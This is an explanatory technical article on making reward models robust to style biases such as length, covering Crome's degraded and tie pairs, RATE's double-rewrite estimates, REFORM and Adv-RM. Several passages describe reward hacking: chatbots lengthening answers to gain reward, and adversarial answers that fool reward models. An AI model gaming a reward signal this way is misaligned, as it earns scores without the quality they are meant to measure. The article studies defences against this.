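The method helps even though the loss of quality is obvious. Liu and colleagues raised the RewardBench accuracy of a pairwise reward model from 80.61% to 84.15% with borrowed answers, including both pairs with a winner and ties. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found the approach effective. Obvious pairs can evidently be useful when they break a link between style and the label, even if they contain little information about quality.

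### What language models change without being asked

Counting words reveals the length changes in the global-warming example, but other off-target changes are harder to see. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied them because its aim was to measure how much a given attribute affects a reward model's score. The obvious method is to have a language model rewrite an answer to change that attribute and compare the scores before and after, but this works only if the rewrite changes nothing else.

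Researchers asked GPT-4o to change one attribute of an answer and leave the rest alone, but it often made other improvements. It corrected spelling mistakes nearly every time, whatever the requested change. In a set of chatbot conversations, the researchers had it reverse the sentiment of each answer twice. If the rewrites had altered only sentiment, the reward scores should have returned to where they started, but their distribution had shifted.

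One answer, from a forum where people explain things in simple terms, discussed first-person shooter games in loose, mostly lower-case prose. GPT-4o made it longer, and its score rose from 0.117 to 0.155. When GPT-4o then shortened it, the score fell only to 0.147. So most of the increase came from something other than length, probably GPT-4o's tidier writing.

In another case, a chatbot had replied that it didn't know what "task rabbit" meant and asked the user to clarify. When asked to make the reply more positive, GPT-4o replaced the request for clarification with a cheerful explanation of the Task Rabbit service. Rewrites meant to change only style can therefore change quality too, and the reverse also happens.

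The problem arose partly because some answers lacked the attribute to be changed. For example, a neutral question about folding clothes has no sentiment to reverse, and two rewrites turned it into one about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Crome could have similar trouble when its model has to lower an attribute that an answer barely has.

### Comparing a rewrite with its own rewrite

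Reber and colleagues' remedy is to stop using the original answer in the comparison. They rewrite the answer to remove the attribute, rewrite the result to put the attribute back, and compare the two rewrites. For an answer that had the attribute to begin with, the estimate is

effect of the attribute = score of the second rewrite − score of the first rewrite

GPT-4o has now rewritten both texts, so both have its corrected spelling and polished phrasing, which should cancel out in the subtraction. For answers that lacked the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the order of subtraction is reversed. The final estimate is the average over many answers.

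To test this, they chose an attribute that shouldn't matter, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then put spelling mistakes into the reviews that did start with one. The scores for one review were:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Misspelled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("It wsa great to see...") | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite ("Great to see...") | No | No | −5.6 |
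| Second rewrite ("It was great to see...") | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite method's error grew as Reber and colleagues misspelled more words, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

They also applied the method to several highly ranked reward models. The estimated effect of length was much smaller than a plain comparison of long and short answers had suggested. They conclude that the length bias reported in reward models may be largely a product of how people measure it. Length may still be a problem, but this finding is a reason to be careful about how much of a reward model's improvement we credit to removing such a bias.

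Another of their findings supports using both degraded and upgraded pairs. Making helpful answers unhelpful can change the reward by a substantially different amount, on average, than making unhelpful answers helpful. A reward model that responds correctly when an answer gets worse may therefore not respond as well when an answer improves.

### Whether rewriting twice would improve degraded pairs

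Developers could use the same idea to build training data, by repairing each degraded answer and pairing it with the repaired version instead of the original. Both answers would then carry traces of the rewriting model. Cost would not be a serious obstacle, since Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

But the off-target changes cancel only if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to the effect of the attribute. Corrected spelling meets the first condition, because GPT-4o fixes mistakes whether it is making a review positive or negative. Changes in length violate it when the attribute is completeness, because removing a step shortens the answer and restoring the step lengthens it. The repaired answer would therefore still be longer than the degraded one.

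Content is also harder to repair than sentiment. A model can turn a negative review positive by changing a few words. But it would need the original answer or knowledge of climate science to refill the empty cells in the global-warming table, and it might introduce new errors.

Srivastava and colleagues tried an alternative to Crome's irrelevant-query ties. They had a model restore the lost quality in a degraded answer while keeping its style, then paired the restored answer with the original as a tie. This should teach a reward model to ignore the traces of rewriting. They found that the restored content did not perfectly match the original, and they point out that some style attributes change along with the quality attribute. When the model puts a missing explanation back, the answer returns to roughly its original length, so the tie pair contains almost no difference in length for the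 reward model to learn to ignore.

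## Checking and selecting the degraded pairs

Rewriting models sometimes change the wrong thing or change too little, so Crome filters their rewrites before training on them. A language model first verifies that each rewrite lost or gained the intended quality. A confidence filter then discards pairs that are too easy for a baseline reward model trained only on the original preference data.

### Asking for a verdict on each rewrite

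To verify a degraded answer, Srivastava and colleagues give the rewriting model the user's question, the original answer, the rewrite, and the list of elements that raise or lower the attribute. They ask the model to identify which elements changed, confirm that the attribute is "noticeably weakened, not subtly reduced", and look for unintended changes. The model returns "Pass" if only the named attribute became significantly worse, and "Fail" otherwise. They run the same check in the other direction on upgraded answers.

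A model checking its own rewrite has a finished text to read, but it may repeat the mistakes it made while writing. Suppose it wrongly believes that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest. If an answer makes this claim and the model "degrades" it by stating the opposite, the answer becomes more accurate, but the model will probably still approve the rewrite as less accurate. A different model might catch the error.

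The request also reveals which answer is the original and that the other one should be worse. A stricter test would be to show the model the two answers in random order and ask which is more accurate. The model also has too little information to detect off-target changes, because it gets the elements for only one attribute, without the names of the other four, and the request doesn't mention length or tone.

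### Nine passes and one failure

In the global-warming example, nine of the ten rewrites passed. The one meant to make the rejected answer more concise failed. It removed the column headings and the reference to a missing table but left both descriptions unchanged. The published verdict doesn't include a reason. The model could justifiably have failed the rewrite because removing the headings made the format worse, or because cutting the answer from 64 words to 55 wasn't a significant improvement.

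Some of the passes are harder to justify. The completeness rewrite emptied both description cells, so it no longer explained how either cause warms the planet. The rewriting model had listed missing causal links as lowering accuracy and missing context as lowering clarity. By those criteria, the rewrite reduced accuracy and clarity as well as completeness, yet it passed. The format rewrite, which introduced a table but didn't include one, and the conciseness rewrite, which added a correct explanation, also passed.

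Still, four of the five degraded answers are clearly worse than the original, and the wordy fifth one is arguably worse. In this example, the check was better at confirming that quality had dropped than at confirming that nothing else had changed. Missing an off-target change is less harmful than accepting a wrong label. An off-target change may let the reward model get a pair right for the wrong reason, but a wrong label trains it to prefer the worse answer.

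RRM doesn't need a language model to verify its pairs, because it always labels the on-topic answer as better than the one borrowed from another prompt. Liu and colleagues assume that even a rejected answer is acceptable for its own prompt, since a language model usually wrote it in response to that prompt. The label can be wrong when the on-topic answer is useless, but assigning it doesn't require anyone to judge a subtle rewrite.

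### Keeping the pairs a baseline model finds hard

After verification, Crome runs the baseline reward model on each new pair. Srivastava and colleagues credit this filter to Liu and colleagues. For a degraded pair, let p be the probability the baseline gives to the worse answer being preferred. The label sets the target for p at 0, and Crome keeps the pair only if

|p − target| > 0.2

Here are three possible results for degraded versions of the blue-sky answer:

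| Baseline's probability for the worse answer | Distance from the target | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Drop |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | Keep |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | Keep |

In the top row, the baseline already scores the worse answer well below the original, so training on the pair would change little. At 0.45 it scores the two answers almost equally, and at 0.90 it scores the false explanation much higher. Crome also keeps some pairs the baseline ranks correctly, such as one with a probability of 0.25. A probability of 0.2 corresponds to a score gap of about 1.39 in a Bradley-Terry model, so Crome drops a degraded pair when the original scores at least that much higher than the rewrite.

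For tie pairs, the target is 0.5, so Crome drops those to which the baseline assigns a probability from 0.3 to 0.7. Srivastava and colleagues describe the filter as keeping pairs on which the baseline is uncertain or incorrect, which is true of degraded and upgraded pairs but not of ties, because an uncertain baseline is correct about a tie. In the remaining ties, the baseline clearly prefers one of two answers that are equally useless for the prompt. This preference probably comes from style, which the tie pairs should teach the reward model to ignore.

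Verification removes degraded pairs in which the rewrite's loss of quality is too subtle, and the confidence filter removes those in which the loss is obvious to the baseline. The remaining pairs should be those in which the rewriting model rates the rewrite as clearly worse but the baseline does not. The baseline may lack the information needed to detect the error, or the rewrite's style may mislead it.

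The filter may therefore reduce the correlation between length and quality in the rewrites. In the global-warming example, the better answer was longer in eight of the ten pairs. A baseline that favours long answers would easily rank many such pairs correctly, but would often be wrong when the better answer was shorter. Suppose the better answer is longer in 80 of 100 pairs, and the filter drops 75% of those 80 but only 25% of the other 20. That leaves 20 pairs in which the better answer is longer and 15 in which it isn't, so the share of pairs in which it is longer falls from 80% to 57%.

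These drop rates are invented, but the same thing should happen with any style cue that the baseline overrates, even if nobody has identified the cue. The filter doesn't help with a cue that the baseline ignores. If the better answer in the rewrites is always longer and the baseline has no preference for length, training on the surviving pairs could create one.

### How the filter concentrates label errors

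A pair can also seem hard because its label is wrong. Suppose verification passes 1,000 degraded pairs, but in 50 of them the rewrite isn't worse than the original. A sensible baseline would give these rewrites a probability of about 0.5 or higher, so assume that all 50 survive the filter. If the filter drops 70% of the 950 correctly labelled pairs as too easy, 285 remain. The mislabelled pairs then make up about 15% of the remaining 335, up from 5% before filtering.

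More generally, if a fraction e of the pairs are mislabelled and the filter drops a fraction d of the sound ones, the mislabelled share afterwards is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − d))

| Mislabelled before filtering | 50% of sound pairs dropped | 70% dropped | 90% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| 5% | 10% | 15% | 34% |
| 10% | 18% | 27% | 53% |

This is close to the worst case, because the filter would probably remove some mislabelled pairs too. For example, the baseline might confidently prefer the original because it is longer, even though the rewrite is just as good. If the filter dropped half of the 50 mislabelled pairs, mislabelled pairs would make up 8% of the remainder instead of 15%.

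The filter can't distinguish a mistake by the baseline from a mistake in the label. A probability of 0.90 could mean that the baseline favored the rewrite for its confident tone, or that the rewrite really is better. The filter keeps both kinds of pair, and both have a large effect on training because it adjusts a reward model most on the pairs the model gets most wrong.

One remedy would be a second, stricter check after the filter. Far fewer pairs remain by then, so a stronger model or a person could check them at lower cost. Srivastava and colleagues mention further checks at this stage and give automated fluency scoring as an example. Fluency scoring would catch garbled text, but not a fluent rewrite that is as good as the original.

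### How many pairs remain and what they cost

Srivastava and colleagues discard most of the pairs they create. They describe the amounts as multiples of the original dataset:

| Data | Multiple of the original | Approximate number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original preference pairs | 1 | 60,000 |
| Raw degraded and upgraded pairs | 10 | 600,000 |
| Raw tie pairs, 2025 preprint | 1 | 60,000 |
| Raw tie pairs, ICLR 2026 version | 10 | 600,000 |
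| Final training set, including the originals | 3.5 | 210,000 |

The two versions of the paper give different numbers of raw tie pairs but the same final size. They also report the same main RewardBench scores, so they probably describe the same experiment and one of the raw-pair counts is wrong. About 150,000 added pairs remain in either case, which is 23% of the raw pairs by the preprint's count and 12.5% by the conference version's.

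In the preprint, Srivastava and colleagues started with only 60,000 tie pairs, so at least 90,000 of the 150,000 surviving pairs must be degraded or upgraded pairs. Verification and filtering together would then have removed between 75% and 85% of the raw degraded and upgraded pairs. Srivastava and colleagues don't report how many pairs each step removed, but a filter that drops 70% of sound pairs, as in the example above, is plausible.

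Writing the 600,000 answers cost about $120 at Gemini's price of $0.40 per million output tokens, which implies about 500 tokens per answer. Training took 15 hours on eight A100 GPUs and cost about $300. Kaushik and colleagues paid their crowd workers 65 cents per rewrite, and at that rate 600,000 rewrites would have cost $390,000.

The $120 covers only the text the model wrote, not the two full answers that verification sends it for every rewrite. The confidence filter also requires training the baseline and running it on the raw pairs. Scoring a pair typically takes about a third of the computation of training on it, so scoring the preprint's 660,000 raw pairs could take about as much computation as the final training run. Srivastava and colleagues name the cost of making the pairs as a limitation, though Crome still beat RRM when they gave RRM up to 50% more data to compensate.

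### Searching for answers the reward model misjudges

A filter can only choose among existing rewrites, so if none of an answer's rewrites confuses the baseline, the filter discards them all. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which instead uses the reward model to guide the writing towards answers that the model scores wrongly.

They look for two kinds of mistake. In one, a good answer scores lower than the rejected answer from the original pair. To find such cases, they take a language model trained to write preferred answers and intervene at every token. The model proposes its five most likely next tokens, the reward model scores the unfinished answer with each of them added, and the method picks the token with the lowest value of

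reward − α × log(probability of the token)

The second term keeps the text readable by favouring likely tokens, and α sets its weight. The plus sign in the published formula is presumably a misprint, because it would favour unlikely tokens. The method should produce an answer that belongs to the preferred kind but gets a low score.

The opposite mistake is scoring a bad answer higher than the accepted one. To find such answers, REFORM uses a language model trained on reversed preferences, so that it writes bad answers, and picks tokens that raise the reward. These pairs are closer to Crome's degraded pairs, because they contain worse answers that the reward model overrates. But REFORM doesn't start from a good answer and remove one quality, so nothing keeps the style the same.

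Pathmanathan and Huang apply this search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, the ones the reward model ranks correctly with the most confidence. They cite earlier evidence that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. They keep only the new answers that reverse the ranking. In Crome's terms, the reward model has to give the worse answer a probability above 0.5, whereas Crome's filter requires only 0.2. They add the corrected pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch.

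They tested this with Mistral 7B on two datasets, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless and PKU BeaverTails. The table compares the number of training pairs with those RRM needs, and gives accuracy on unaltered test pairs:

| Dataset | Original pairs | REFORM pairs | RRM pairs | Ordinary accuracy | REFORM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-Harmless | 42,537 | 46,790 | 340,296 | 63.28% | 62.69% |
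| BeaverTails | 73,907 | 81,297 | 591,256 | 68.75% | 67.01% |

REFORM adds about 10% to each dataset, while RRM makes it eight times as large. REFORM's increase would reach 10% if both new answers for every selected pair reversed the ranking, which seems unlikely, so its totals may be upper limits. The small losses in accuracy may be due to chance, because each test used only 512 pairs and the losses amount to about three and nine pairs.

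In return, the reward model became more robust on average. Pathmanathan and Huang had another language model alter good answers by padding them, repeating harmful phrases, or misspelling or capitalising harmful words. REFORM's accuracy generally fell less than the ordinary reward model's or RRM's, though capitalisation was a slight exception. However, some of the answers found by the search contain the same misspellings and stray capitals, so these tests partly measure resistance to flaws the model was trained on.

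The search was better than random changes or a list of attributes at finding good answers that the reward model underrated, but no better at finding bad answers that the model overrated. When the search could choose among ten or more tokens instead of five, it found more of these overrated answers, but the text was less readable.

### Label errors in the search results

Searching for disagreement makes correct labels even more important. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 assess whether the new answers were of the intended kind, but they used the assessments to evaluate the method and didn't remove unsuitable answers from the training data. REFORM assumes that an answer is good or bad according to which language model wrote it.

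One of their examples shows why this is risky. A user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The accepted answer suggests glitter or confetti, and the rejected one suggests dirt, cat litter and crushed vitamins that might cause an allergic reaction. The search produced a rambling, misspelled refusal, which scored −3.56 against 0.73 for the rejected answer. Counting this as a mistake by the reward model assumes that the refusal is better. That assumption is defensible on safety grounds, but someone who wanted a harmless prank might reasonably disagree.

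Corrected mistakes also can't replace ordinary training data. When Pathmanathan and Huang trained the existing BeaverTails reward model further on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell from 68.75% to 51.51%, which is close to guessing. Adding a penalty for changing the model's internal representations raised this only to 52.32%. Training from scratch on the old and new pairs together gave 67.01%. Crome likewise keeps all the original pairs alongside the filtered ones.

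*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* uses a second reward model to guard against wrong labels. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that the reward model under attack scores highly and the second one scores very low. Adv-RM keeps an answer only if the first model scores it above the average ordinary answer and the two models disagree by at least 1.96 standard deviations more than usual. It then pairs that answer with an ordinary answer of above-average score and labels the ordinary one as better.

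Selection requires extreme disagreement between reward models because mild disagreement is weak evidence that an answer is bad. In an experiment, the researchers trained two reward models on the same data in different orders and used a third, larger one as the standard of quality. Among ordinary answers, the disagreement between the two models had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05), but among answers from the adversarial search, where disagreement was much greater, the correlation was −0.70.

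Adv-RM fooled three leading reward models more than 80% of the time, according to human and AI judges. Some of the answers it found had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. But some of the unsuccessful attempts may have been answers that the judges didn't consider worse, and those would be mislabeled if they entered the training data.

Adv-RM repeats its search on each new reward model, whereas Crome's filter runs once, before training. Each round added about 1,000 pairs, and after two rounds the search no longer succeeded. Chatbot training with the resulting reward models could run for three times as many steps as with ordinary ones before reward hacking appeared.

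## What each kind of pair changes in the reward model

Crome trains its reward model on original, degraded, upgraded and tie pairs together. For each pair, a loss measures how far the model's prediction is from the label, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. We can use the loss formula to work out which habits each kind of pair can change.

### One loss for winners and ties

For a pair with a winner, let d be the better answer's score minus the worse answer's score. The Bradley-Terry model gives the label a probability of σ(d), and the loss is −log σ(d), which shrinks as the gap grows. A tie has no winner, so Crome averages the losses for the two possible results. The total is

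L = sum of −log σ(d) over original, degraded and upgraded pairs
+ λ × sum of −½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)] over tie pairs

The number λ sets how much each tie counts. Srivastava and colleagues used λ = 1, so a tie counts as much as any other pair. In an appendix they describe tuning λ on held-out data, but they report no other value. The formula sums the losses instead of averaging them, so doubling the number of ties would have about the same effect as doubling λ.

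The table shows both losses at several gaps. The push is how strongly training moves the gap, and in which direction.

| Gap d | Loss with a winner | Push on d | Loss for a tie | Push on d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | +0.88 | 1.13 | +0.38 |
| 0 | 0.69 | +0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | +0.27 | 0.81 | −0.23 |
| 2 | 0.13 | +0.12 | 1.13 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.02 | +0.02 | 2.02 | −0.48 |

A pair with a winner always pushes the score gap d up, though only weakly once the model already scores the winner well above the loser. A tie pushes d by ½ − σ(d), which is positive when d is below zero and negative when d is above zero. The tie loss is therefore smallest at d = 0, when the two answers have the same score.

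Crome's confidence filter selects pairs by the size of this push, which equals the distance between the baseline model's probability and the label's target. A threshold of 0.2 therefore keeps the pairs that would move the baseline's gap most. For a tie, these are the pairs with a gap of more than about 0.85 in either direction.

A tie affects only the gap between two scores. The loss is the same whether two off-topic answers both score 5 or both score −5, so Crome's ties can't teach a reward model that an off-topic answer deserves a low score. RRM teaches this with pairs in which an on-topic answer beats one borrowed from another prompt. Crome has to rely on the original data and on rewrites that lose relevance.

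Both versions of the Crome paper print a minus sign before λ, although the tie term already contains one. With the formula as printed, the total loss could fall without limit as the gaps between tied answers grew. Srivastava and colleagues explain that the term should bring the gap close to zero, so the intended sign must be plus.

### A reward model with two weights

A real reward model has billions of adjustable numbers. A model with only two is enough to show the main effects:

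r = wc × correctness + ws × style

Let correctness be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let style be length in units of 50 words. After each pair, training changes each weight by

step size × push × difference between the answers in that feature

If the two answers don't differ in a feature, its weight doesn't move. Suppose both weights are 1 and the step size is 1. The three main kinds of pair then have these effects:

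| Pair | Change in wc | Change in ws |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair: the correct answer is also 50 words longer | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Clean degraded pair: same length, one answer is wrong | +0.27 | 0 |
| Style-only tie: same content, one answer is 50 words longer | 0 | −0.23 |

An ordinary pair raises the weights on correctness and length equally, because it doesn't show which of the two led to the label. A clean degraded pair raises only the weight on correctness. A style-only tie moves the weight on length towards zero, whether that weight starts out positive or negative.

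Suppose that training ends with wc = 3 and ws = 1. A correct answer then scores 3 points more than a wrong one of the same length, but each extra unit of style (50 words) adds 1 point to the wrong answer's score. The wrong answer ties at 150 extra words and wins if it is longer than that. With ws = 0, the correct answer wins by 3 points whatever the lengths.

More degraded pairs could raise wc to 6, and a wrong answer would then need over 300 extra words to beat a correct one. That may be enough when the reward model compares two ordinary answers. It is less reassuring in reinforcement learning, because any length bonus above zero lets a wrong answer win if it is long enough, and a chatbot can keep lengthening its answers while its score rises.

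Setting ws to zero isn't enough either. With wc = 0.1 and ws = 0, the correct answer scores higher, but its predicted chance of being preferred is only 52%. Almost any other cue, such as a confident tone, could outweigh a lead that small.

### How the pairs work together

A degraded pair never changes ws directly, but it can slow the growth of ws by changing how the model responds to ordinary pairs. Suppose both weights start at zero and training runs for three rounds with a step size of 1. Each round includes one ordinary pair in which the correct answer is 50 words longer, plus any extra pairs listed in the table. The last column shows how many extra words a wrong answer needs to get the same reward as a correct one.

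| Pairs in each round | wc | ws | Extra words needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50 |
| Ordinary and degraded | 1.75 | 0.79 | 111 |
| Ordinary and style-only tie | 0.96 | 0.69 | 70 |
| All three | 1.76 | 0.54 | 162 |

Adding degraded pairs reduces the final style weight, ws, from 0.95 to 0.79. The degraded pairs increase the content weight, wc, so the model ranks the ordinary pair correctly with more confidence, and the ordinary pair then raises both weights less. Adding more ordinary pairs would not reduce ws in this way, because they raise the two weights equally.

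At first, the model has no preference for length, so ties have little to correct. Their effect grows as ws grows. Over a longer run, ws eventually falls back towards zero with ties, whereas without them it can only rise, because every pair that affects it pushes it up.

A neural network separates correctness and length less cleanly, because it uses many of the same internal numbers to judge both. Training on a degraded pair could therefore shift its response to length slightly in either direction.

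Upgraded pairs have the same effect as degraded pairs in this model, because only the difference between the answers matters. A real reward model may respond differently to an improvement than to a degradation, as Reber and colleagues found for helpfulness.

### When ties alone would be enough

Ties contain no examples of lost quality, but they can still make a reward model more sensitive to it. Suppose the correct answer is always 50 words longer in the ordinary pairs, and labellers choose it 90% of the time. Suppose also that the model has one weight for correctness and one for every 50 extra words. Any two weights that add up to about 2.2 fit these labels equally well, because σ(2.2) is about 0.9. If both weights start at zero, training raises them together to 1.1 each, and a wrong answer with 100 extra words then scores higher than a correct one. Adding ties between equally good answers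 of different lengths pushes the length weight towards zero, so the correctness weight has to rise towards 2.2 to fit the ordinary pairs.

Style-only ties pull ws to zero, and wc then has to rise to 2.2 to fit the labels on the ordinary pairs. With these weights, the model scores the correct answer higher regardless of length. The ties don't show the model which answers are correct, but they prevent it from attributing the effect of correctness to length.

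Ties alone are therefore enough when the ordinary pairs already contain plenty of contrasts in quality and the labels follow those contrasts. Three things can go wrong:

- **The answers rarely differ in correctness.** If both answers to most prompts are right, or both repeat the same error, ordinary pairs give wc little push. Ties remove the bonus for length, but the model still can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.
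- **The labels follow style.** Suppose the answers are equally correct and labellers choose the longer one 90% of the time. Ordinary pairs then pull ws towards 2.2 while ties pull it towards zero. With equal numbers of each, it settles at about 0.85. The bonus shrinks but survives, and wc stays where it was.
- **Several qualities change together.** If accurate answers are also complete in the ordinary data, ties can remove the bonus for length but can't show how much accuracy and completeness each contribute. A chatbot could then earn a high reward for a complete answer that is inaccurate.

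Degraded pairs help with all three problems. They add contrasts that the ordinary data lacks, their labels don't depend on labellers' taste in style, and changing one attribute at a time separates accuracy from completeness. They are therefore more useful when the existing preference data contains less information about quality. A developer with a small or carelessly labelled dataset gains more from them than one whose labellers carefully compared many right and wrong answers.

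### Ties under an unrelated prompt

In Crome's main tie pairs, unlike style-only ties, the two answers can differ in content. In one published example, the original prompt asks about themes in *The Chances*, a comedy by John Fletcher. Both answers describe the play and list its themes, with some differences in wording and detail. Srivastava and colleagues replace the prompt with one about RS232 and RS485, two standards for connecting electronic devices. Neither answer addresses the new prompt, so they label the pair a tie.

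In the two-weight model, an irrelevant-query tie works like a style-only tie. Both answers have zero correctness for the new prompt, so their rewards can differ only because of style, and the tie pushes ws towards zero.

A neural network has another way to get these ties right, which is to ignore style only when an answer is off-topic. Adding a third weight allows for this:

r = wc × correctness + ws × style + wb × relevance × style

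Let relevance be 1 for an on-topic answer and 0 for an off-topic one. With wc = 3, ws = 0 and wb = 1, the model scores every off-topic answer at zero, so it correctly ties the two answers in every irrelevant-query pair. But it still gives on-topic answers a point for every 50 words, so a wrong answer with 200 extra words scores higher than a correct one.

Srivastava and colleagues come close to describing this behaviour. In their example, a reward model has learned to favour bullet points, and they write that the ties teach it to reward bullet points only in answers that are relevant to the prompt. This is weaker than teaching it to ignore bullet points altogether, and it leaves the bias in place for almost every answer a chatbot would write.

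The network might still learn to ignore style everywhere, since one rule for all prompts is simpler than two. Both rules fit the ties perfectly, so the formula doesn't determine which one the network learns.

Ties made from paraphrases don't leave this gap, because both answers stay under the original prompt. But a paraphrase can lose content, and training on the tie then lowers wc, the reward model's weight on correctness. Suppose a paraphrase keeps the original length but drops a fact worth half a unit of correctness. With wc = 3, the original correctly scores 1.5 points higher. Training on the tie pushes the two scores together, which lowers wc by 0.16 in one step.

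Irrelevant-query ties avoid this error because no fact about a play helps to answer a question about cables. This is Srivastava and colleagues' main argument for them. They prefer ties that require no rewriting because changing an answer's style can also change its quality, and vice versa.

### When the degraded answer is also shorter

A degraded pair leaves ws unchanged only if both answers have the same style. If the rewrite omits a correct explanation and is 50 words shorter as a result, the answers differ in both features, like the ordinary pair in the first table of weights. Training then raises wc and ws equally, so the reward model learns to prefer longer answers as well as correct ones.

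Each pair changes a feature's weight in proportion to how much the two answers differ in that feature, so a large difference in length does more damage than a small one. Crome's completeness rewrite of the global-warming answer removed 80 words, or 1.6 units of length. If the loss of completeness counts as one unit of quality, the pair raises the weight on length 1.6 times as fast as the weight on quality.

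A rewrite that adds words has the opposite effect. When the worse answer is 50 words longer and both weights are 1, its bonus for length cancels the better answer's lead for correctness, so d is zero. One step then raises wc by 0.5 and lowers ws by 0.5. This update is much larger than the one from a clean degraded pair, because the model scored the two answers equally. Padding some degraded answers beyond their original length would therefore counter a length bias, although padding all of them could train a preference for short answers.

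Crome produces a few such pairs by accident when it treats conciseness as a quality. In the global-warming example, the wordy rewrite is 83 words longer than the original, which almost exactly offsets the 80 words lost in the completeness rewrite. Across the nine rewrites that passed verification, the better answers contain 153 more words in total than the worse ones. If every pair had equal influence, the net effect would still favour longer answers, by an average of 17 words per pair.

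Irrelevant-query ties can counter this if Crome builds them from the same answers. Suppose every degraded answer is 50 words shorter than the original, and each of these pairs also appears as a tie under an unrelated prompt. The degraded pair raises ws and the tie lowers it. With wc = 1, the two effects balance when ws is about 0.66. With wc = 3, they balance at about 0.16, because the model already ranks the degraded pair confidently, so that pair has little effect on ws.

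So ties reduce the preference for length that imperfect rewrites create, and they do it best in a model that already recognises quality well. This assumes the model applies what it learns from off-topic answers to on-topic ones. If it doesn't, it will still prefer longer on-topic answers.

### What the preprint's theorem covers

The 2025 preprint's theorem, whose error bound barely grows with the number of style attributes, uses a larger version of the two-weight model. Srivastava and colleagues set each attribute to +1 or −1. The true reward depends only on the quality attributes, but the learned reward can also use the style attributes and the product of any two attributes.

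The smallest interesting case has one quality switch, C for correct, and one style switch, S for long:

r = a × C + b × S + g × C × S

The last term lets correctness matter more in long answers than in short ones. Degrading a correct answer flips C from +1 to −1 and leaves S fixed, so the score falls by 2a + 2gS. This is 2(a + g) for long answers and 2(a − g) for short ones, so pairs of both lengths are enough to work out a, the value of correctness, and g, the effect of length on that value. The weight b cancels, so degraded pairs don't show whether the model gives a separate bonus for length.

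Because of this cancellation, the number of style attributes matters little. With 5 quality attributes and 1,000 style attributes, the learned reward has 505,515 possible terms, but 500,500 of them contain only style attributes and never change in a clean degraded or upgraded pair. The proof only has to cover the other 5,015. Standard results on sparse regression show that the number of examples needed to choose among many candidate terms can grow slowly as the number of candidates increases.

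But the pairs can't set b to zero, so the theorem relies on the fitting method to do it. Among all the weights that fit the pairs exactly, the method selects those with the smallest total absolute value. Since b doesn't affect the fit and any nonzero value would increase that total, the method sets it to zero.

Crome's training loss contains no such rule. It also includes the original preference pairs, which push b up whenever better answers tend to be longer. The theorem leaves out these pairs and all the ties. The theorem's protection against style therefore comes from a fitting method that Crome doesn't use.

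The theorem also assumes that the model is fitted to the exact difference in true reward between each answer and its rewrite, whereas Crome has only a label for which answer is better. It guarantees exact recovery only when the number of terms in the true reward is less than about one eightieth of the number of quality attributes. Even if the true reward depended on a single attribute, the guarantee would require a list of more than about 80 attributes, and Crome uses five.

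### Problems with the proof

The proof has another gap, which more attributes wouldn't close. Suppose there are 100 quality attributes, the true reward depends only on correctness, and every answer in the dataset is confident. The terms "correct" and "correct and confident" then change together in every pair, so no number of rewrites can show which one determines the reward. Both terms also give weights of the same total size. Yet according to the theorem, the method will find the right one.

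The error is in a step that treats the terms as nearly independent, which requires the average squared change in each term to be close to 1. But each rewrite flips only one randomly chosen quality attribute, so with 100 attributes, a given attribute changes in only one pair in a hundred. When it does change, it changes by 2, so the average squared change is 0.04. The theorem needs an extra condition, such as a good mix of answers with and without each style attribute. A developer would want that mix anyway, so that the reward model is trained on lost correctness in both confident and hesitant answers.

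The most doubtful assumption is that changing quality never changes style. The style terms in the proof cancel because of this assumption. Srivastava and colleagues' own diagram of a degraded or upgraded pair contradicts it, because it divides style attributes into those that stay fixed during a rewrite and those that get "dragged along" with quality. The causal graph in their conference paper also shows quality and style influencing each other. The empty table cells in the global-warming rewrite, from Crome's data, are an example of style changing along with quality.

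If every rewrite that removes a step also turns a long answer into a short one, C and S flip together. The score then falls by 2a + 2b, so the pairs determine only the sum of the two weights, no matter how many pairs of this kind are added. A weight of 1 on correctness and 0 on length fits as well as the reverse. The theorem's fitting method can't distinguish them either, because both sets of weights have the same total size.

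If the rewriting model replaced the missing step with filler in even one pair out of ten, those pairs would show the effect of quality at constant length, and exact fitting could separate a from b. Crome's actual training would separate them more slowly, because the other nine in every ten pairs would keep raising both weights. Still, checking that some rewrites of every attribute keep their original length is much easier than making every rewrite perfect.

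Srivastava and colleagues use the diagram to explain that Crome needs ties because degraded and upgraded pairs can't teach a model to ignore style if style changes along with quality. This is a good argument for ties, but it means the theorem applies only when style doesn't change along with quality, in which case this reason for using ties is absent. The preprint contains no proof for the combined method under the conditions shown in its diagram.

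Srivastava and colleagues dropped the proof from the conference version, along with the theorem that defined an "error vector". They kept a remark, just after the training loss, about how the size of that vector depends on the number of quality attributes.

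## What Crome's reward models achieved

Crome's best reward model averages 87.84% on RewardBench, compared with 82.54% for RRM and 81.22% for a plain reward model trained only on the original preference pairs. Most of the lead over RRM comes from the Safety and Reasoning parts of the benchmark. On several other tests Crome gains little or falls behind.

### Six comparisons with RRM

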